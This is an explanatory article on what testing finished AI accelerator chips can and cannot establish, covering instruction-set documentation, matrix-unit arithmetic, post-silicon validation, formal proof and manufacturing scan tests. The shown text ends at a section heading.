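# What testing a finished AI chip establishes, and what it leaves unverified

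## From specification to finished chip: what there is to verify

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for neural-network arithmetic, mainly multiplying large grids of numbers (matrices). The best-known examples are NVIDIA's data-centre graphics processors, or GPUs; others include AMD's Instinct chips and Google's Tensor Processing Units. A leading accelerator contains tens of billions of transistors and dozens of layers, so engineers have to run it to find out whether it works. They run programs on the first finished chips to catch design mistakes (post-silicon validation). They give every later copy a short electrical test before sale (manufacturing test), and they expose samples to weeks of heat and high voltage to find out how often chips will fail in use (reliability testing). When a chip fails, specialists look for the physical cause (failure analysis).

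In nearly all of this testing, an engineer applies an input, reads the output and compares it with a specification, a simulation of the design, or another chip. What a pass proves depends heavily on which reference is used, how complete it is and who has access to it.

### From instruction set to server

At the highest level, a chip is checked against its instruction set, which lists the operations it offers to software and the result each must give. The instruction set also defines the format of each instruction and the pattern of bits that encodes it, as NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* explains. A typical entry might specify adding the 32-bit numbers in two registers (small storage cells inside the processor) and putting the sum in a third. It does not specify how to build the adder, so Intel and AMD can both sell processors for the x86-64 instruction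 set with quite different circuits inside.

Designers then write a hardware description, which is code that sets out, for each clock step, which values move between which storage cells and what happens to them on the way. Software translates this into a netlist, which describes the design as logic gates and the wires between them. Chen, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation*, describe the route from behaviour to gates as traditionally "manual, error-prone, and immensely time-consuming". The next step is the layout, which gives the position of every gate and the path of every wire, drawn as shapes on each layer of the chip. Tools check the shapes against thousands of manufacturing rules, many of them negotiable between factory and customer. On a large design, the rounds of routing, simulation and checking can add weeks.

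Up to this point, the chip company is in charge. It keeps the hardware description, netlist and layout as trade secrets. But it relies on design software from a handful of vendors and usually buys some ready-made circuit blocks, so even the company takes part of the chip on trust.

The layout then goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The foundry or a specialist supplier turns each layer of the layout into a mask, a patterned plate that shapes the light used in printing. The foundry then prints many copies of the chip, layer by layer, onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. The Taiwanese firm TSMC dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only source of the printing machines needed to make them, according to *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study by Harack, Trager and colleagues of how states could check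 each other's compliance with AI agreements. The foundry or a contractor cuts up the wafer and mounts the working pieces in packages, next to stacks of memory in most AI accelerators.

Few buyers handle a bare chip. According to the *Business* section of NVIDIA's annual report for fiscal 2026, the company typically delivers data-centre hardware as modules, subsystems or whole racks, and one design from its Blackwell generation joins 72 GPUs to 36 general-purpose processors. The hardware often passes through server makers, integrators or distributors before it reaches the final user. NVIDIA describes its supply chain as concentrated mainly in Asia and expanding in the United States and Latin America.

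Knowledge of the chip is therefore split among the companies that design, make and buy it. NVIDIA has the netlist, but TSMC runs the factory and works from the layout, normally without seeing the hardware description. The buyer has a sealed package and some manuals. A government or independent laboratory starts with only what the buyer has, unless the companies agree to open their files. Harack and colleagues expect firms and their home states to resist any joint checking of production that would expose trade secrets.

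### What runs on the circuitry

Firmware is software from the manufacturer that starts the chip, sets clock speeds and voltages, and handles many of the security functions. The manufacturer can replace it after sale, so a chip can behave differently later than it did in testing, even if its circuits are unchanged.

Users supply the programs, and a small one shows how the layers fit together. NVIDIA gives the example of adding two lists of numbers, whose main line is `c[index] = a[index] + b[index]`. A compiler turns this line into simpler steps that work out which list position this thread of execution handles, stop if the position is past the end, load one number from each list, add the two numbers (`add.f32`) and store the sum. A second tool translates those steps into binary code for one type of GPU. On NVIDIA's Turing generation, each binary instruction takes up 16 bytes, or 128 bits.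 *NVLift* (Wan, Tan and Tian, 2026), a project to make such code readable for security analysts, breaks these down into 12 bits that name the operation, 80 that hold the operands, 4 that set a condition for running it, 24 that control scheduling and 8 that are unused.

The instruction set specifies what `add.f32` must return, but not what the sum is for. The same addition can be part of a weather forecast or of training a language model.

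### A published instruction set on top of a mostly unpublished one

The steps in that example belong to PTX, a virtual instruction set, which specifies a processor that nobody manufactures. NVIDIA documents it in *PTX ISA*, which had reached version 9.3 by May 2026 and has chapters on the machine model, the rules for memory and the instructions. PTX is meant to stay stable across GPU generations. The driver, the software that connects a GPU to the rest of the computer, can translate PTX into native code when the program starts, so an application compiled for a Turing GPU in 2018 can run on a Blackwell GPU in 2025.

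The hardware executes a different language called SASS, which changes from one generation to the next and can change even within a generation. For example, binary code for some of NVIDIA's Ampere chips will not load on the GA100, which is also an Ampere chip.

For SASS, NVIDIA's *CUDA Binary Utilities* lists instruction names with a few words beside each. The entry for HMMA, a matrix instruction of the kind that AI depends on, is "Matrix Multiply and Accumulate". NVIDIA last updated the manual on 2 November 2026, and its instruction reference now extends to Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Wan and colleagues note that the descriptions omit instruction formats, the use of operands, possible side effects and even the number of general-purpose registers (there are 256, one of which always reads as zero). "Partly documented" seems a fairer description of SASS than "undocumented", the term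 Avalos and Rogers use in *EoSS*, a paper due to appear at a computer architecture conference in 2027. NVIDIA publishes the instruction names but mostly not their exact behaviour.

Outsiders can recover much of the specification for NVIDIA's GPU instructions. Avalos and Rogers extracted instruction specifications from data inside NVIDIA's own tools and ran the results on real GPUs, which gave them between 443 and 1,239 executable instruction classes per generation, from Volta to Blackwell. Wan and colleagues worked one instruction at a time. For `IMAD R0, R7, R0, R4`, they based their initial guess on a similar instruction in the PTX manual, which multiplies and adds. Such guesses are often right. Mesa's *External Hardware Documentation and Resources*, a reading list for developers of open-source graphics drivers, describes the PTX instruction `redux` as almost identical to the hardware instruction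 of the same name. But instructions that share a name can behave differently, so the researchers tested their guess in a debugger. They paused a program just before the `IMAD` instruction, put known values into the three source registers, ran that one instruction, and checked whether R0 now held R7 × R0 + R4. The method covered 47 Turing instructions, which make up 88.39% of all the instructions that occur in popular NVIDIA libraries. The researchers confirmed their reading on five of the eleven complete GPU programs they translated.

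The missing detail matters most in matrix multiplication. A matrix unit multiplies pairs of numbers and adds up the products, and the total can depend on how many bits the adder keeps. Suppose it adds 1 to 16,777,216 (2 to the power of 24), then adds 1 again. An adder that keeps 24 bits drops the ones and returns 16,777,216, while one that keeps 25 bits returns 16,777,218. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) cites experiments that found 24-bit accumulation in NVIDIA's V100, 25-bit in the A100 and 26-bit in the H100, three successive data-centre GPUs. Researchers had to work out the V100's internal precision and rounding by experiment because no document gave them. Somebody who got different answers from a V100 and an H100 on the same numbers could not have looked up whether either chip was faulty.

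Researchers have since worked out much of how GPU matrix units do arithmetic. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, built software models of the units in four GPUs, up to the B200. They chose inputs that would expose single-bit differences, drafted a model from the chip's outputs, compared model and chip on randomised inputs of ten million values, and repeated the process until the two agreed on every bit. Valpey, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication*, wrote a mathematical model of three generations of these units that an automated solver can analyse. They confirmed many earlier findings and overturned one about how the chips round while accumulating. They also used the model to show that a published algorithm for getting extra accuracy from these units was, for certain inputs, less accurate than the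 one it was meant to improve on.

Such models are a limited standard for checking chips because they are derived from the chips themselves. If every H100 had the same mistake in its adder, the model would include that mistake as correct H100 behaviour. Checking a chip against the model can therefore expose one bad copy among many good ones, but not a flaw in the design.

PTX partly avoids this problem because its specification exists independently of any chip. But a test in PTX exercises the translator and the chip together, so a wrong answer could come from either. A right answer is evidence only about the machine instructions that the translator happened to produce. Avalos and Rogers had to work in SASS to measure some parts of the hardware that PTX programs cannot reach.

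None of this secrecy is technically necessary. AMD publishes machine-readable files that list the instructions, encodings, operands and data formats for its accelerators from the MI100 to the MI350. Still, *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* works out the exact arithmetic of the matrix units by experiment, which suggests that a published instruction set can leave the last few bits of a result unspecified. The chip companies have fuller specifications than they release, so what they leave out limits what an outsider can establish much more than what NVIDIA or AMD can.

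### Three ways for a chip to be wrong

Suppose a chip's adder returns a wrong sum. The cause may be a design bug. For example, the hardware description may mishandle a rare case of rounding. Every copy of the chip then gives the same wrong answer, so comparing two copies won't reveal the bug. Finding it requires checking the sum against a specification or an independent calculation.

A chip can also have a manufacturing defect even if its design is correct, such as a wire broken by a speck of dirt. A good copy of the chip or a simulation of the netlist is an adequate reference for detecting these defects. The testing is difficult because each chip has billions of places where a flaw could occur, and the factory has to test every chip it sells.

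The remaining possibility is that somebody along the chain has deliberately added or changed circuitry (a hardware Trojan) to give the chip a hidden function, perhaps one that stays idle until the chip receives a particular secret input. The alteration might be in every copy or only one. Ordinary tests check whether a chip does what its specification requires, and an altered chip may meet every requirement while also doing something extra.

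### Five questions

Together with wear over time and the choice of program, these possibilities give five separate things to find out about a finished accelerator.

1. *Is the design right?* Engineers compare early chips with the instruction set. A good answer carries over to every copy of the same design, but only for the cases that somebody tried.
2. *Is this copy sound?* The factory compares each chip with the responses that the netlist predicts, often through a scan test, which loads bits into the chip's internal storage cells and reads them out again.
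3. *Will it stay sound?* Chips wear out, and some that pass on the first day fail in the first months. The evidence is statistical and comes mostly from other chips.
4. *Does it do anything else?* This asks for proof of an absence. A developer's forum post, *Introducing SASSquatch*, presents a tool that tries out instruction codes on NVIDIA GPUs and reports a few that appear in no manual. Undocumented instructions need not be sinister, but they show that the public list is not the whole chip.
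5. *What is its owner using it for?* A perfect answer to the other four leaves this one untouched.

All five matter to people who want to govern AI through its hardware. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip that would stop the chip from operating without valid firmware and, where the rules require one, a current licence. CNAS intends the module first for export controls, and perhaps later as a way for developers to prove what they report about large training runs. Such a hardware-enabled mechanism does little good if the module has a bug, if it fails after a year, or if somebody has built in a way around it. CNAS concedes that the commercial versions of these technologies are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical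 access to the chip. Harack and colleagues judge that even a state with extensive resources probably cannot prove that a finished leading-edge chip is compliant without destroying it. They add that an inspector can learn only a limited amount from an inventory of a data centre's hardware, because general-purpose chips can do many different jobs.

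## Post-silicon validation: checking the first chips against the instruction set

Engineers start looking for design bugs long before they have a chip, by simulating the hardware description on ordinary computers. *Post-Silicon Validation in the SoC Era* (Mishra, Morad and Ziv, 2017) puts such a simulation at about a billion times slower than the finished chip. At that speed, starting an operating system, which takes the chip a few seconds, would take years.

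Bentley's *Validating the Intel® Pentium® 4 Microprocessor* (2001) describes how Intel checked the Pentium 4, a processor launched in 2000. Several thousand computers had simulated 238 billion clock cycles by the time Intel sent the design to the factory. A single 1 GHz chip runs that many in about four minutes (Bentley says two, apparently a slip). The team had also logged 7,855 bugs. Simulation found 5,809 of them, reading the code found 1,554, and formal proof and some smaller methods found the rest. Intel traced about one in eight bugs to what Bentley calls a "goof", such as a typing error or a careless copy and paste. After sending the design to the factory, Intel took another ten months to produce a processor it was willing to ship.

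Post-silicon validation, in which the first chips run tests at full speed, takes up much of that interval. The results help the company decide whether to start mass production.

### Running programs on the first chips

Even switching on a new chip is difficult. If it doesn't start, the built-in circuits that would help explain why don't work either. Engineers therefore mount the chip on a special board, turn off complicated features such as power management and security, and look for the simplest configuration that starts reliably. Mishra and colleagues say this usually takes a few days to a week. Turning the features back on one by one can take several more weeks.

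The next job is to check instructions. IBM's engineers write templates for this, because hand-written tests would mostly cover cases that somebody had already thought of. A template might specify a store to memory, then a series of loads from neighbouring addresses, each followed by an addition or a subtraction. A generator can turn one template into a huge number of different programs by filling in the registers, addresses and data at random, with a bias towards awkward events such as two instructions competing for the same memory location.

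Checking a chip also requires knowing the correct result of each test. Before fabrication, IBM's generator works with a reference model, a program that calculates what each instruction should do according to the instruction set. On the chip, IBM uses a faster tool called Threadmill, which runs without an operating system and generates, runs and checks tests in an indefinite loop. IBM left the reference model out of Threadmill to keep it fast. Instead, Threadmill runs each test several times, varying details such as thread priority, and checks that the registers and parts of memory end up the same each time.

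Comparing repeated runs is a much weaker check than comparing a run with a reference model. In 1994 Intel had to recall its Pentium processor because of a division bug. The chip computed 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 as 1.3337 instead of 1.3338. It gave the same wrong answer every time, so repeated runs would have agreed.

Many bugs appear less consistently, though. Mishra and colleagues describe a case in which two blocks of a chip send messages to a third within a clock cycle of each other, when the third block's queue has room for only one. The queue overflows and the system eventually crashes. A slight change in timing makes the problem disappear, so one run fails where another passes. Engineers found some of the hardest functional bugs in IBM's POWER8 server processor by comparing runs.

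IBM also builds circuits called irritators into its processors to trigger disruptive internal events at random. An irritator can, for example, discard the instructions in progress or imitate a request from another chip in a large server. This lets engineers put the processor into rare situations without working out which program would cause them.

Validation teams also run ordinary software on the chips. This compatibility testing commonly covers more than a dozen operating systems, over a hundred peripherals and over 500 applications. IBM regards any bug that first turns up here as one that its generated tests should have caught.

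### Voltage, frequency and temperature

The bugs described so far are logic errors, which every copy of the chip shares. A circuit can also be logically correct but too slow. If a signal arrives after the clock has ticked, the next storage cell stores the old value. Such electrical bugs may appear only when the chip is hot, the voltage is low or the clock is fast, and only in copies whose transistors are slower than usual.

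To find failures that depend on voltage or clock frequency, engineers repeat a test across a grid of both and mark each combination as a pass or a failure on a chart called a shmoo plot. The distance from the chip's intended settings to the edge of the passing region shows how much margin it has. Engineers can then find the slowest path through the circuit by lengthening or shortening individual clock periods, or by probing the chip with a laser.

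Sample size limits what this work can establish about electrical faults because, unlike logic bugs, they may not be present in every chip. *On the cusp of a validation wall*, an article Patra wrote at Intel in 2007, gives the example of an electrical fault that affects one chip in a thousand, when a company can examine only a few hundred chips per million in detail. A sample of 300 chips has a 74% chance of including none with the fault.

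### From a crash to its cause

A failed test might be caused by a design bug, a loose cable, a mistake in the test or a manufacturing defect in that one chip. Engineers first check the set-up and try to make the failure repeatable. They run the same test on another core or another chip, and if it passes there, they suspect a defect. They also switch off parts of the processor to see which ones the failure depends on.

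Once engineers have a real bug, they usually can't fix it straight away, because that would mean making new chips. They have to find a workaround that doesn't hide other bugs and carry on testing. Meanwhile they try to recreate the failure in simulation, where they can see every signal. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Transforming Silicon Bring-Up*, Colin McKellar of the chip designer Imagination Technologies says there is "an element of luck" in this, since the simulation has to produce the same combination of events as the chip.

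On the chip itself, engineers can follow only about a hundred of the billions of signals at a time. Each signal they follow needs wiring to a pin or to a small memory that stores its recent values, so they have to choose the candidates before fabrication, when they don't yet know what will go wrong. Such debugging circuitry can take up 20% or more of a chip's area.

The small memory is also a problem when an error goes unnoticed for a long time. If a chip stores a wrong value and no program reads it for a billion cycles, newer data will have replaced the record of the mistake by the time a program crashes. In POWER8, comparisons between runs often flagged an error millions or even billions of cycles after it happened. IBM's engineers could sometimes get round this with a special mode in which the processor repeated a run cycle for cycle. They recorded a different stretch each time and pieced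 the history together.

Carefully chosen test data can also help engineers trace a bug. SemiWiki, an industry website, describes an example from IBM's later work, in which a bug lost a write when several cores increased the same number in memory. The engineers had each core add a different amount. If three cores should add 1, 10 and 100 and the total is 101, the second core's write was lost.

*Quick Error Detection*, or QED, is a more general method of catching errors soon after they occur. It rewrites an existing test so that the test checks itself as it runs. In an example from *Quick Error Detection Tests with Fast Runtimes for Effective Post-Silicon Validation*, by Lin, Eswaran and colleagues, the original test contains the line `orig[0] = orig[1] + orig[2]`. The rewritten test keeps a second copy of all the data, does the same addition on the copy, and immediately compares the two sums.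 Every so often, all the cores also load variables and their copies from memory and compare them, which exposes errors in the caches and memory controllers.

*QED post-silicon validation and debug* (Lin, 2015), a Stanford thesis, reports that QED cut the delay between an error and its detection from as much as billions of cycles to generally fewer than 1,000, and found up to four times as many bugs as the original tests. The extra checks made tests run up to 100,000 times longer, so Lin and colleagues moved the memory comparisons into small hardware checkers. In simulations of a multi-core processor, these checkers reduced the slowdown by a factor of up to 10,000 and increased the chip's area by 0.4%.

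Another approach, IFRA (Instruction Footprint Recording and Analysis), adds small recorders to each stage that an instruction passes through in a processor (Park and Hong, 2008). Each recorder stores the instruction's identification number and a few bits of information about it, such as its address in the program or a three-bit checksum of its result. Together the recorders hold 60 kilobytes, enough for the last few thousand cycles.

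When the processor fails, engineers read out the recorders, and software checks the recordings for contradictions with the test program. For example, an instruction may have used a number before an earlier instruction had finished calculating it, or the processor may have jumped to an address where the program never sends it. The earliest contradiction points towards the faulty block. Engineers don't have to reproduce the failure or simulate the whole system.

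In simulated trials, IFRA identified the exact place and time of 75% of the electrical bugs that the researchers inserted. For another 21%, it listed the correct place and time along with a few wrong ones, and it missed 4%. The trials used a model of one general-purpose processor from the 1990s, which differs greatly from a data-centre GPU.

Like Threadmill, QED and IFRA miss a divider that is wrong in the same way every time. They detect errors by checking whether two calculations disagree, or whether a chip's behaviour disagrees with the structure of a program, and such a divider causes neither disagreement.

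### IBM's results

Few companies publish what they find in post-silicon validation, but IBM has done so for two generations of server processors. On POWER8, which has 12 cores and over five billion transistors, engineers found about 1% of all bugs only on finished chips, half of them in the first three months. They took ten days on average to trace a medium-severity bug to its cause, and six days for the most serious ones.

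*Post-Silicon Validation of the IBM POWER9 Processor*, by Kolan, Mendelson and colleagues, reports that engineers found 30% more logic bugs than on POWER8, in 80% of the time. SemiWiki's review of the paper adds that the share of bugs found on finished chips rose from 1% to 4%, and that the time engineers took to explain 90% of them fell from 31 days to 17. The improvement in speed may be smaller than it looks, because Mishra and colleagues give the equivalent figure for POWER8 as 12 to 22 days, depending on severity. The two sources must be using different counting methods.

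The larger number of bugs is also ambiguous. IBM credits better methods, such as giving the most productive templates 10 to 100 times more running time before fabrication. But a design with more bugs would also produce a higher count, and a rising share of bugs found on finished chips could mean that simulation had missed more. Neither figure shows how many bugs remained in the processor when IBM began to sell it.

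### Why nobody tests every input

A finished chip is so much faster than a simulator that testers can try every possible input to a small operation. A multiply-add on 16-bit numbers multiplies two of them and adds a third, so it has 2^48 possible combinations of inputs, or about 2.8 × 10^14. At 10^12 combinations a second, testing them all would take just under five minutes.

With 32-bit numbers there are 2^96 combinations, about 7.9 × 10^28, and the same tester would need 2.5 billion years to try them all. A tester a thousand times faster would still need 2.5 million years. Matrix units have even more possible inputs. Khattak and Mikaitis count about 10^77 for a single sum of sixteen products of 8-bit numbers, excluding the running total to which the unit adds them.

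These figures are for one operation at a time, but bugs like the overflowing queue depend on a sequence of operations. Avalos and Rogers recovered at least 443 classes of instruction from each generation of NVIDIA GPU they studied. There are about 3 × 10^26 possible sequences of ten instructions drawn from 443 classes, and running them all at 10^12 sequences a second would take nine million years. This count doesn't include variations in the data or in what the rest of the chip is doing.

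Engineers therefore measure progress by coverage. They list conditions they want to see, such as a full queue or a particular combination of cache states, and count how many their tests have reached. For the Pentium 4, Intel tracked almost 2.5 million conditions inside individual units and had reached nearly 90% of them when the design went to the factory. It had also reached 75% of the more than 250,000 conditions that involved several units at once.

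Coverage can also show that a large set of tests is narrower than it looks. Intel had written over 12,000 new programs to explore the Pentium 4's instruction set, but measurements showed that they used less than 10% of the paths through the processor's internal microcode. The test writers had set up memory to avoid certain slow events, and most of the untested paths handled those events. Once Intel changed the tests, it found several new bugs. A coverage figure still leaves out any condition that nobody thought to list.

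### What proof adds

Formal verification checks a circuit's design by mathematical proof instead of by trial. An engineer writes down what the circuit should do, and software tries to prove that the hardware description does it for every possible input. If the proof fails, the software can often produce an input that triggers the bug.

Intel first used this method on a large scale for the Pentium 4, mainly on its floating-point units and the logic that decodes instructions. The project produced more than 10,000 proofs and found over 100 bugs. Bentley believes Intel's other checks before fabrication would have missed about 20 of them. One bug made multiplication give a wrong result for certain inputs when the processor was rounding up. Bentley puts the chance of hitting it with random numbers at 1 in 5 × 10^20. At 10^12 random multiplications a second, a single failure would take about 16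 years on average to appear.

To prove that a circuit implements its instruction set, engineers work through one instruction at a time. They specify the instruction's effect on the registers and memory that software can see, then prove that the circuit produces that effect from any valid starting state. The same approach can work for an accelerator that takes larger commands, such as "load this block of numbers" or "multiply these two blocks", if each command has an equally exact specification.

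Where no such specification exists, engineers can try to prove consistency. Symbolic QED duplicates calculations, as Quick Error Detection does, and uses a proof tool to search for any short sequence of instructions that would make the two copies disagree. *QED and Symbolic QED* (Devarajegowda, Lonsing and colleagues, 2024) reports an industrial trial on designs that had already been thoroughly checked. The method found every logic bug that traditional methods had found, and some that they had missed. It also cut verification effort by a factor of 8 for new designs and 80 for revisions. The method's own developers reported these results, but the comparison with bugs already on record is a fair test.

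Formal proof is limited mainly by the size of the design. Bentley says that proving the whole Pentium 4 correct was far beyond the tools of the time. According to Patra, formal methods can cover sequences of unlimited length but only in small blocks, while running tests covers much more of the design but only with short, simple sequences.

A proof also applies only to the hardware description, so it doesn't cover a signal that arrives late because the chip is hot, or a broken wire in one copy of the chip. It can't correct a wrong or incomplete specification either. Tests on finished chips complement proof because they exercise the real circuit, though on far fewer cases.

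### Matrix units and the missing reference

Outsiders often lack the specification that both methods need for the arithmetic that matters most to AI. Valpey and colleagues quote NVIDIA's PTX manual on the matrix instruction they studied: "The accumulation order, rounding, and handling of subnormal inputs is unspecified." (Subnormals are numbers too close to zero for a format's usual representation.) Ordinary floating-point arithmetic follows an international standard, IEEE 754, which specifies such details to the last bit. Khattak and Mikaitis explain that a matrix unit would need considerable extra circuitry to follow the standard at every addition, and AI programs tend to tolerate the small errors that result from not following it.

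A chip can return two different answers to the same sum without breaking any published rule. Khattak and Mikaitis had NVIDIA's V100 add 2.25 and two tiny numbers, each equal to 2^-23. When the unit got 2.25 by multiplying 1.5 by 1.5, it returned the exact total. When it got 2.25 by multiplying 1 by 2.25, it dropped both tiny numbers and returned 2.25. The results differ because in the first case the unit holds the product in a form that leaves room for one more bit.

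On the H100, the result of multiplying matrices of 8-bit numbers can depend on which PTX instruction the programmer picks. One instruction converts the numbers to 16 bits and uses the 16-bit unit, which keeps 25 binary digits after the point while it adds. Another uses a dedicated 8-bit unit, which keeps 13. On the later B200, the dedicated unit keeps 25.

AMD's chips also differ from each other. According to *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, the MI100 adds 16-bit products exactly in groups of four and rounds once at the end. It also handles subnormals, which its successors, the MI210 and MI250, do not support in the same 16-bit format. Such differences can affect real programs. Valpey and colleagues cite software for Fourier transforms, a standard tool of signal processing, whose average error fell by about a third from one generation of NVIDIA GPU to the next.

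Experiments can fill in much of the missing specification. *Hawkeye* (2026) reconstructs the steps in NVIDIA's Ampere generation. The unit multiplies with extra precision, adds the products in groups, cutting off the bits that don't fit, and only then converts the total to the output format. But experiments can mislead. An earlier study concluded that the MI100 keeps three extra bits when it adds, but later work found that it loses nothing. Khattak and Mikaitis discovered a quirk in how several NVIDIA GPUs treat extremely small products only because a user of their software reported a mismatch.

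Without an exact reference, an outside laboratory has to accept any answer within some tolerance, so a design bug whose errors stay within that tolerance could go undetected indefinitely.

### Known bugs in chips on sale

Even where the specification is exact, companies sell chips that they know depart from it. They publish lists of these departures, called errata, which typically describe what triggers each bug, its effects and any workaround. Many of the bugs are never fixed in hardware. Wagner (2008), in *An Effective Verification Solution for Modern Microprocessors*, observes that processors regularly reach the market with design errors and proposes adding circuits to patch those errors in the field.

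A company has good commercial reasons to accept this. New chips are expensive, a late launch can lose sales, and a firmware or software update can often avoid the bug. When IBM graded the severity of POWER8's bugs, it considered how much a workaround would reduce performance. Frank Schirrmeister of Cadence, which makes chip-design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that the decision to send a design to the factory "is not determined by the chip being perfect" but by deadlines and sufficient confidence.

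Sometimes the workaround is to withdraw part of the instruction set. In 2014 Intel found a bug in a group of instructions called TSX, which help threads share memory, and issued an update that switched them off in processors it had already sold.

### What "implements its instruction set" can mean

The claim that a chip implements its instruction set, taken literally, covers every instruction, input and sequence, and no amount of testing can establish that. Tests support a statistical claim. If a chip passes N random tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 3 in N inputs of the same kind. Khattak and Mikaitis compared their models with real GPUs on ten million random values, so even if each value had been a separate test, the bound would be about 3 in ten million. To rule out a bug as rare as the one in the Pentium 4's multiplier with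 the same confidence, a tester would need 1.5 × 10^21 passing tests, which would take about 48 years at 10^12 tests a second.

The phrase "of the same kind" matters as much as the number, because passing tests on random operands is weak evidence about rare sequences, and passing at room temperature is weak evidence about a hot chip in a data centre. The bound also assumes that nobody designed the failure to avoid the tests, since deliberate evasion is a separate problem.

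The defensible claim is therefore that, apart from the published errata, a particular revision of the design with particular firmware gave the results required by a named reference in a stated set of tests, over a stated range of voltage, frequency and temperature. For some blocks, a proof may extend the claim to every input, provided the factory built the chip as the hardware description specifies. For matrix units, the reference may not specify the last few bits of the result.

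For a leading accelerator, this can be strong evidence, because its maker has run an enormous number of tests and customers have since run far more programs. But the manufacturer holds the test plans, coverage figures and proofs needed to judge how strong the evidence is.

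## Testing every copy for manufacturing defects

Once a company accepts a design, its foundry starts mass production, and the main concern shifts from design errors to manufacturing defects. Engineers verify a design once, but they have to test every chip made from it (Hamdioui, *VLSI Test Technology and Reliability*, 2009). A manufacturing test can pass a defective chip, which is called a test escape, or reject a good one, which costs the company a sale.

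### From wafer to finished package

Testing starts before the factory cuts the wafer into dies, the pieces of silicon that will each become one chip. In wafer probe, fine needles touch each die's contacts to supply power and test signals. The factory discards dies that fail, because defects cost more to find later. McDermott (2018), in *Introduction to Design For Testability (DFT) & Manufacturing Test*, puts the cost of finding a fault at no more than 10 cents on the wafer and up to $1,000 once a customer has the product.

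A bad part can cost much more in an AI accelerator, because it can ruin a finished package that *Burn-In at an Inflection Point* (Israni, 2026) values at $20,000 to $40,000 or more. One example in the paper is a package with a compute die that has an 80% chance of working, eight memory stacks that each have a 95% chance, and optical parts that have a 60% chance. If a factory assembled these without testing them first, only 32% of the packages would work. Without the optical parts, the figure would be 53%.

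The memory stacks can account for over half the cost of a package, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Accelerators Usher In New Era For IC Test*. Each has up to about a dozen memory dies on a base die, which contains circuits for checking them. Electronic Design's *When AI Meets HBM* lists four points for testing: the base die on its wafer, the memory dies before stacking, the completed stack, and the finished package. Some manufacturers also plan to test individual dies after cutting, since sawing can damage them. Semiconductor Engineering's *Singulated Die Test Ensures Stacked Die Quality As Power Density Rises* adds that a tester can control the temperature of a single die better than that of a die on a wafer.

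Assembly creates thousands of new connections between dies. Testers can't touch most of these, so they send signals through test circuits built into the dies. At final test, the factory checks the packaged chip and measures its performance. It may then run real software on the chip in a system-level test. Many manufacturers also use burn-in, which means heating the chips and raising their voltage for a time so that weak ones fail before sale.

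### A scan test on a small circuit

A tester can touch only a chip's external contacts. To let a scan test reach the storage cells inside, designers add a small switch to each cell, and in test mode these switches link the cells into long chains. Bits then move along a chain one cell per clock step.

Suppose three cells, A, B and C, feed two logic gates. An AND gate puts a 1 on wire N if A and B are both 1. An OR gate then outputs 1 if either N or C is 1, and a fourth cell, D, stores the result. To find out whether a defect is holding wire N at 0, engineers would proceed as follows:

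1. Find inputs that expose the fault. A and B must both be 1, so that N should be 1. C must be 0, because otherwise the OR gate outputs 1 whatever the state of N. The netlist predicts that D will be 1, while the faulty circuit would give 0.
2. Put the chip in test mode and shift 1, 1 and 0 into A, B and C.
3. Return it to normal mode for one clock step, so that D stores the output of the OR gate.
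4. Go back to test mode, shift the result out and compare it with the prediction. The inputs for the next test can shift in at the same time.

Software does the first step automatically for each fault on a list. The simplest list comes from the stuck-at fault model, which assumes that a defect holds one wire permanently at 0 or 1. With five wires (three inputs, N and the output to D), the example has ten possible stuck-at faults. Four tests expose them all:

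| A, B, C | Expected D | Stuck-at faults exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | A, B, N or D at 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | A, C, N or D at 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | B, C, N or D at 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | C or D at 0 |

Fault coverage is the share of the listed faults that a set of tests exposes. The first two tests cover eight of the ten faults, or 80%, and all four cover 100%.

On a real chip, shifting bits takes most of the test time. Suppose a chip has 10 million storage cells in a single chain and shifts 100 million times a second. Each test would take a tenth of a second to load, and 10,000 tests would take 17 minutes. With 1,000 shorter chains loaded in parallel, the same tests would take one second. An accelerator with thousands of identical cores can save more time by copying each test to all of them and comparing the results on the chip, as Daniel Simoncelli of the test-equipment maker Advantest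 explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Accelerator Testing Depends On DFT Innovations*.

A chip can also generate its own test inputs, a method called built-in self-test. In McDermott's example, a chain of three cells with a feedback connection steps through seven different three-bit values before repeating. Another circuit condenses all the outputs into a short signature, which should match the one predicted for a good chip. A defective chip might produce the right signature by coincidence, but this is unlikely. A bigger problem is that these inputs can take a long time to detect a fault that appears only with a rare combination of bits.

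### Defects that are not stuck wires

McDermott describes the stuck-at assumption as "Not quite true, but works well in practice". A poor connection, for example, may slow a signal without blocking it. In the transition fault model, which covers this case, a wire changes too slowly from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

Testing for a transition fault takes two steps. To check whether N rises fast enough, the tester first sets A, B and C to 0, 1 and 0, which makes N 0. It then changes A to 1 and has D store the result one full-speed clock period later. If D contains 0, the signal arrived too late.

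In this model, all the delay is in one place. Tests based on it can therefore miss a path on which many gates are each slightly slow, as *Exploring the Mysteries of System-Level Test* (Polian, Anders and colleagues, 2021) points out. Chips that run at low voltage to save power are particularly vulnerable, because lower voltage magnifies small differences between transistors.

Defects inside a gate can also escape these tests. None of the four tests in the table sets N and C to 1 together, so despite their 100% stuck-at coverage, they would miss a flaw in the OR gate that appeared only for that combination. To catch such flaws, engineers use the cell-aware fault model. They simulate breaks and short circuits inside each type of gate, work out which inputs would expose them, and add those inputs to the tests. Polian and colleagues report that this has caught many more defects in some products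 but has helped less in others, apparently because those products have more timing errors.

More detailed fault models need more tests and computing time, and they help only if they resemble the defects that occur. Jennifer Dworak of Southern Methodist University warns in Semiconductor Engineering's *Strategies For Detecting Sources Of Silent Data Corruption* that tests adding the last bit of coverage tend to fit the model better than they fit real defects.

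### Why a design bug passes

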